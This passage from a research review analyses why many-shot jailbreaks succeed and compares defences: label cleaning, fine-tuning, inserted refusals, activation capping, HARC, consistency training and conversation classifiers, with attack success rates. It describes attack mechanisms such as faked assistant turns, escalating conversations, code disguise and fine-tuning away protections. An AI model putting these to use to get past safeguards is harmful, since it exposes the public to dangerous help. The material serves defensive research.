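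In the parcel script, the subject of parcels or the clipped question-and-answer format might act as the marker. An assistant could then be indiscreet whenever a question resembles the earlier ones but discreet about diaries. Researchers who asked about the diary in a different format would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the model had only been repeating the form of the earlier answers.

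Repeating a format can also affect a model by evoking a persona. In another experiment, Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the facts without markers, then added ordinary assistant answers to the prompt. The first four to eight answers made the model more likely to identify as Hitler, even though their content was evidence against that identity. The researchers think the question-and-answer format resembled the training data closely enough to bring back the persona, until the content of the answers outweighed the effect of the format. If harmful demonstrations sometimes work this way, changing their format could reduce compliance even when a persona is the immediate cause.

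A good test would therefore include questions outside the demonstrated task, some in the same format as the demonstrations and some in a different one. Some questions should be close to the demonstrated subject and others far from it, but a model whose character had changed should be able to reveal the change in its answer to any of them. Multiple-choice answers would help separate the model's judgement from its tone. The demonstrations should be calm and factual, because a test with eight openly evil replies can show that models pick up malice, but not what they learn from ordinary compliance.

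## What each explanation implies for defences

Each explanation suggests a different defence. If models comply because they repeat earlier answers, developers should weaken that repetition. If the examples suggest a new character, developers should keep the model in its usual one. If refusal has stopped working, developers should strengthen it. Researchers have built defences of all these kinds, and several sharply reduce harmful answers. But a defence's success doesn't confirm the explanation behind it, because the defence can work for largely unrelated reasons. Researchers also haven't published tests of some of these defences against harmful demonstrations.

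### Cleaning labels and training on many-shot prompts

Chat software marks each turn as the user's or the assistant's. It can strip these markers from whatever a user submits, so that the user can't pass off invented replies as the assistant's own. The user can still write some other label before each reply, but the model's training gave that label no special meaning.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and also fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot prompts that ended with the assistant behaving properly, half with the real markers and half with invented labels. The others were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve the model's ability to learn from examples.

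The table gives the percentage of replies that a judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, considered appropriate after 48 demonstrations (28 in the third set).

| Demonstrated behaviour | Original model | Labels cleaned | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, first set | 56 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Harmful answers, second set | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Harmful answers, third set | 79 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
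| Insults | 4 | 27 | 100 | 99 |

Cleaning the labels stopped nearly all the harmful answers, but most replies were still insulting when the demonstrations were insulting. Fine-tuning worked against both the harmful answers and the insults.

In the first result, invented labels flattened the slope of the learning curve only for harmful answers. For insults, Ackerman and Panickssery measured the same slope with real and invented labels. Anil and colleagues, whose label experiments used insults, also found that unfamiliar labels left the slope unchanged, and if anything the labels made demonstrations more effective. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the slope flattened partly because Llama-3.1-8B is too weak to work out what the invented labels mean. If so, cleaning would protect larger models less.

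The second result more directly challenges Anil and colleagues, whose safety training didn't slow the model's learning from demonstrations. In the newer experiment, fine-tuning changed the slope for insults from −0.013 to 0.001, where zero means extra demonstrations have no effect. Ackerman and Panickssery credit the invented labels in their training data. Without those labels, the improvement didn't extend beyond the training set.

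For the first set of harmful answers, a slope of −0.011 remained. From this they project that the fine-tuned model would begin to give harmful answers at roughly 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. They describe that as four times the model's context window, but Kim and colleagues gave the same model prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. The protection could therefore fail at prompt lengths well below the longest the model has been given.

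Fine-tuning did little harm to ordinary use. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original at labelling each digit in a string of ones and zeros as odd or even, a task it could learn only from examples. It also refused fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous. In long ordinary conversations, though, the judge preferred the original model's reply 53 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22 per cent. The fine-tuned model explained less, and Ackerman and Panickssery think more varied training conversations would fix this.

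This evidence does not identify priming as the explanation. If fine-tuning had only weakened copying in general, the model should also have become worse at learning from harmless examples, although the number puzzles may have protected that ability. The model seems to have learned to discount runs of bad answers specifically. It might be less likely to repeat them, or it might no longer treat them as evidence about its own character.

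Label cleaning also fails to distinguish the two explanations, because both predict that it should help. After cleaning, the labels on the earlier replies no longer match the real marker that opens the model's reply, so copying should weaken. The earlier replies also look less like the assistant's own, which should weaken persona inference.

One experiment hints that it matters who seems to be speaking. Ackerman and Panickssery also trained the model to predict the impostor's bad replies, to try to sharpen the difference between the impostor and the real assistant. The slopes became much flatter, but they did not pursue the method because the model might also have been learning the bad behaviour.

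### Weakening the copying heads

Switching off copying heads would be the most direct defence against priming, but it has not been tested on harmful demonstrations. The head-removal experiments described earlier suggest that the side effects would depend heavily on which heads the developer switched off.

Switching off the heads that copy from earlier text would also make a model worse at following useful examples, which work through similar mechanisms. Suppose a shop gives a model ten gift tags in its house style and asks for an eleventh. The model has to pick up the layout, the tone and perhaps some stock phrases from the ten tags. A copying head helps it do this, but the same head also copies from answers that the assistant should have refused to give. A developer could switch off the heads only when a prompt contains harmful answers, but that would require a reliable way to detect such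 prompts, and a developer who had one could block the prompts instead.

The closest evidence comes from another part of Ackerman and Panickssery's work, where they tried to protect the model by steering it instead of training it. They wanted it to perceive the impostor's replies as the user's text. They steered at many layers and strengths, using directions related to whether the model recognises text as its own and directions that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Every version either was too weak to help or disrupted normal in-context learning along with the jailbreak.

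They then fine-tuned the model with the directions in place to let it adapt to them, but this did not reliably beat fine-tuning alone. They also taught the model to pick out words marked as the assistant's. It learned to do so perfectly, but its refusals did not improve. These experiments show how hard it can be to disrupt learning from bad examples without also disrupting learning from good ones. They don't show that removing attention heads would fail, because they did not target heads.

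### A refusal at the end of the prompt

Chen and colleagues add one fixed exchange to the prompt, in which a user makes a harmful request and the assistant refuses. The software inserts it after the user's own request, just before the model replies. The table gives the attack success rate (%) against Llama-3.1-8B on two standard collections of harmful requests.

| Position of the refusal | HarmBench | AdvBench |
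|---|---|---|
| No refusal added | 63.5 | 74.8 |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| Middle of the demonstrations | 42.5 | 51.2 |
| After the user's request | 4.2 | 4.5 |

The same exchange lowered the HarmBench rate from 39.5 to 3.5 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and from about 10 to just over 4 per cent in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An older method that inserts ten safe examples into the prompt lowered Llama's rate only to 55.0 per cent, so the number of examples evidently doesn't explain the difference.

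The size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain because the paper's main table and text are inconsistent. The table lists rates of 63.5 per cent for Llama and 39.5 per cent for Qwen, both for prompts with 32 demonstrations. In the text, Llama reaches 63.5 per cent at 64 demonstrations, while Qwen's rate is 22.0 per cent at 32 and rises to 39.5 per cent by 256. The defence clearly works in either case, but its effect on Qwen at 32 demonstrations may be only about half as large as the table indicates.

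Chen and colleagues explain the result as implicit fine-tuning. In their account, each harmful demonstration acts like a small step of harmful training, and the refusal acts like one large step in the opposite direction. This account does not easily explain the effect of position, because their equation does not depend on the order of the examples.

They also describe the refusal as moving the request's activations back towards the harmful region. In models such as Llama, however, the activations at each token depend only on the text up to that token, so an exchange that comes after the request can't change the activations at the request, only those at later positions.

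Priming would explain the effect of position if recent exchanges prime more strongly than distant ones, which would also fit Dai and Patel's results on order. Persona inference needs a similar assumption, that the model gives far more weight to the latest turn. In the parcel script, each disclosure multiplied the odds of an indiscreet assistant by nine, and a refusal would divide them by nine. Without the extra weight, one refusal would cancel only one of 32 disclosures.

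In the paper's tests, placing a refusal just before the model's answer raised refusals of harmless requests by at most 1.6 percentage points. Llama's refusal rate rose from 9.0 to 9.2 per cent on one test and from 8.0 to 8.4 per cent on another. Qwen's rose from 19.3 to 19.7 per cent and from 1.6 to 3.2 per cent. If priming simply made a model repeat the last reply it had read, the models would have refused almost all of these requests. So if the refusal works by priming, the priming must depend on whether the new request is harmful.

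The model might also be refusing the wrong request, because it reads the user's request, then a different request and a refusal, before it replies. The judge would still count this as a successful defence. On ordinary tasks, the model does seem to answer the user's request despite the added exchange. Llama solved 77.8 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems with the exchange and 78.1 per cent without it, which would be impossible if it were not answering those problems.

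Chen and colleagues do not report a test that combines harmful demonstrations, a harmless question and the added refusal. If the model answered the question, it would still be following the user's request and distinguishing harmful from harmless, whereas a refusal would mean the defence works mainly by disrupting the conversation. They also didn't test the refusal between the last demonstration and the user's request, so the large drop between the middle position and the end could come from the refusal being more recent or from its placement between the request and the reply.

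The same exchange reduced the success rate of two other kinds of jailbreak to zero. One of them, a conversation that escalates gradually, had succeeded every time against GPT-4o on AdvBench, and it doesn't depend on a long run of harmful demonstrations. The added refusal may therefore work as a general reminder to refuse harmful requests. If so, its success is weak evidence about what the demonstrations had done to the model.

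### Holding the model to its usual persona

If harmful demonstrations give the model a new character, a developer could try to prevent the change inside the model. *The Assistant Axis* does this with a method called activation capping. Let $v$ be the model's activations, $d$ the direction of the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ the lowest position on the axis that the developer will allow. At each token the software replaces the activations with

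$$v - d\,\min(v\cdot d-\tau,\;0).$$

If $\tau$ is 5 and the model's position is 3, the software adds 2 in the direction of the usual assistant. If the position is 7, the software changes nothing. Ordinary steering always shifts the model, whereas capping acts only when the model has moved too far from its usual character.

The researchers set the limit close to the assistant's average position and applied it to 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested it on 1,100 prompts, each pairing a harmful question with an instruction to play a character likely to answer it. Without capping, such prompts produced harmful answers 65 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent, so a rate of 80 per cent would fall to about 32 per cent.

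The models' scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall, and a few rose slightly. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose the layers and the limit based on results from the same tests. The tests also left out fiction and role play, where a user may have good reasons to want a different character. In one example, Qwen still played a broker who deals in inside information, but steered the user towards legal alternatives or refused.

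This is good evidence that a change of character can cause harmful answers when the prompt explicitly asks for a new character. Harmful demonstrations do not include such a request, and the researchers did not test them. The conversation with the broker suggests that capping might do little against them. When the researchers ran that conversation without capping, requests for practical explanations gradually moved Qwen back towards the assistant end of the axis, until it refused a harmful question in half of the attempts. A script full of calm, practical answers could keep a model above the limit throughout, so capping would never take effect.

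If capping the model along the Assistant Axis failed to stop it from following harmful demonstrations, that would not refute changed intent. Zhong and Li found that a compliant persona lay in a direction almost unrelated to that axis, so the cap could miss it. A successful cap would be more informative, particularly if capping the model along random directions had no effect.

### Tying refusal to the recognition of harm

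A model can represent a request as harmful and still fail to refuse it. *HARC* tries to close this gap by training the model so that recognition and refusal occur together. Let $p_h$ be how closely the activations at the end of a request match the harmfulness direction, and $p_r$ how closely those just before the answer match the refusal direction. For a harmful request, the training penalty is

$$\max(0,\,m-p_h)+\max(0,\,m-p_r),$$

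where $m$ is the level that both should reach. If $m$ is 0.3 and a jailbreak leaves $p_h$ at 0.4 and $p_r$ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.2, and the model can remove it only by raising the refusal signal. For harmless requests, training penalises any activity along either direction. A matching penalty covers the first 32 tokens of the answer, so that the model can still stop if it recognises the harm only once it has begun to write. Two further terms teach it to write refusals and keep its harmless answers close to the original model's.

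The researchers compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data and with RepBend, which also changes how a model represents harmful text. The table gives percentages for Llama-3.1-8B. The attack success rates and ability scores are averages over several tests, while the refusal rates come from a single test of harmless requests that look dangerous.

| Training | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused | Score on general abilities |
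|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 43.0 | 10.9 | 66.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7 | 23.9 | 64.7 |
| RepBend | 7.8 | 87.8 | 55.1 |
| HARC | 9.2 | 3.5 | 67.0 |

RepBend was slightly safer but refused nearly everything that looked dangerous. HARC made the model much safer and less likely to refuse the harmless requests on this test, though on a second test its refusals rose slightly, from 7.4 to 8.1 per cent. In Qwen2.5-7B, HARC cut the attack success rate from 63.2 to 13.3 per cent, and refusals fell on both tests. But the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning doesn't isolate the effect of the link between harm and refusal, because HARC also had the term that kept harmless answers close to the original. That term alone might account for much of the difference in unnecessary refusals.

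The method worked least well when the model barely detected any harm. When the request was disguised as code, the attack's success rate fell only from 35 to 29 per cent in Llama and from 42 to 34 per cent in Qwen. The researchers expected this, because the training can only strengthen an existing signal. Anyone with access to the weights can also remove the protection by training the model on about 160 harmful examples.

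The jailbreaks in these tests did not include harmful demonstrations. If HARC did stop many-shot jailbreaking, that would show that the harm signal survives a long run of demonstrations. It would not show that a long prompt had weakened refusal, because a stronger link between harm and refusal should also help a model that had been primed or had taken on an unscrupulous character. If the protection instead faded as demonstrations accumulated, the drift that Chen and colleagues observed might be a real loss of recognition after all.

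### Training for consistency

A model that refuses a plain request but answers it inside a jailbreak can already produce a suitable reply. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) record the model's refusal of the plain request, then train it to give the same refusal when jailbreak text surrounds the request. A second version trains the model to match its activations on the jailbreak prompt to those on the plain request, without using the reply.

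Training on replies was much more effective. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reduced the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 67.8 to 2.9 per cent, while training on activations reduced it only to 52.2 per cent. But training on replies also made the model answer fewer harmless requests that looked suspicious. On one test, the share it answered fell from 98.1 to 73.1 per cent, compared with 95.2 per cent after activation training. The trade-off was better in Gemma 3 27B, where the jailbreak success rate fell from 76.4 to 11.0 per cent and the share of answered requests fell from 97.1 to 89.4 per cent.

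These tests use requests designed to look harmful, so the losses in everyday use should be smaller. Irpan and colleagues also chose settings that favoured safety quite strongly, and they expect adding examples of harmless requests to the training data to help.

The model's activations suggest that it has not learned to ignore the jailbreak text. Irpan and colleagues checked this in a smaller model, using the related problem of models agreeing with a user's wrong answer. As training made the replies to prompts with and without the wrong answer more alike, the activations for the two prompts moved further apart. The model had apparently learned another way to produce the same reply.

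Developers could apply the method to harmful demonstrations by treating the demonstrations as the surrounding text. Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning comes close to this, although they took the proper replies from existing datasets. But earlier turns often matter. If a user has explained that she bought all the presents and lost her list, the assistant should tell her what is in the red parcel. A model trained to answer as if the conversation had just begun would refuse. Varied training data might teach the model which parts of a conversation to disregard, as varied phrasing helped in experiments by Klerings and colleagues.

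Success with consistency training wouldn't point to weakened refusal either. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) notes that it has been used to reduce persona drift as well as jailbreaks. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested it on models deliberately trained to misbehave. The training suppressed emergent misalignment, which many researchers attribute to a change of persona, but made sycophancy worse. The paper recommends dealing with sycophancy first, because training a model to be consistent helps only if its usual behaviour is good.

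### Classifiers that screen conversations

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and have a second system check the conversation, which doesn't require knowing why the model complied. Anthropic described such a system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The system refused an extra 0.38 per cent of real conversations and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report a version that needs only 3.5 per cent as much extra computing as the older design. A simple probe reads the guarded model's activations during every conversation and passes about 5.5 per cent of conversations to a separate language model, which judges the reply together with the prompt. In a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests. The probe flagged harmless scientific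 questions more often than the other classifiers did, so the system may affect scientists more than these averages suggest.

People paid to break the system spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on it. They found one serious weakness, but no method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. On an older system, 695,000 attempts exposed 13 serious weaknesses. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would expose about 3.7, so finding only one suggests an improvement but could partly be luck. Experts working outside the programme completely broke an intermediate version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

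The system depends partly on the guarded model recognising harm, because the second classifier examines a conversation only if the probe detects something suspicious in the model's activations. Harmful demonstrations could therefore be a problem if they make the model represent a harmful request as harmless. But a prompt containing hundreds of harmful answers should be unusually easy to flag, however the model represents the final request. The tests of the probe on past jailbreaks don't settle this, because Cunningham and colleagues cut the conversations to 20,000 tokens, much shorter than the longest many-shot prompts.

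A more serious limitation is that these classifiers look only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they would not stop a model from helping with fraud. Robustness can vary greatly between subjects. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of the red team (which simulates attacks on AI systems) at Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other kinds of harm.

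Protection has improved where developers have worked on it. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the institute took minutes to find a general jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in a later one, although it could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes that later model as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer trajectories, and credits new safety training methods.

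Classifiers and label cleaning also require control over the software that runs the model. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't make other people use either defence, so the developer has to rely on training, which those people can undo.

If demonstrations change a model's intent, the model might still play a character with no respect for privacy even when a perfect classifier blocks its dangerous instructions. That character might tell a user to read a flatmate's diary, and a classifier that detects weapons instructions would not block this advice.
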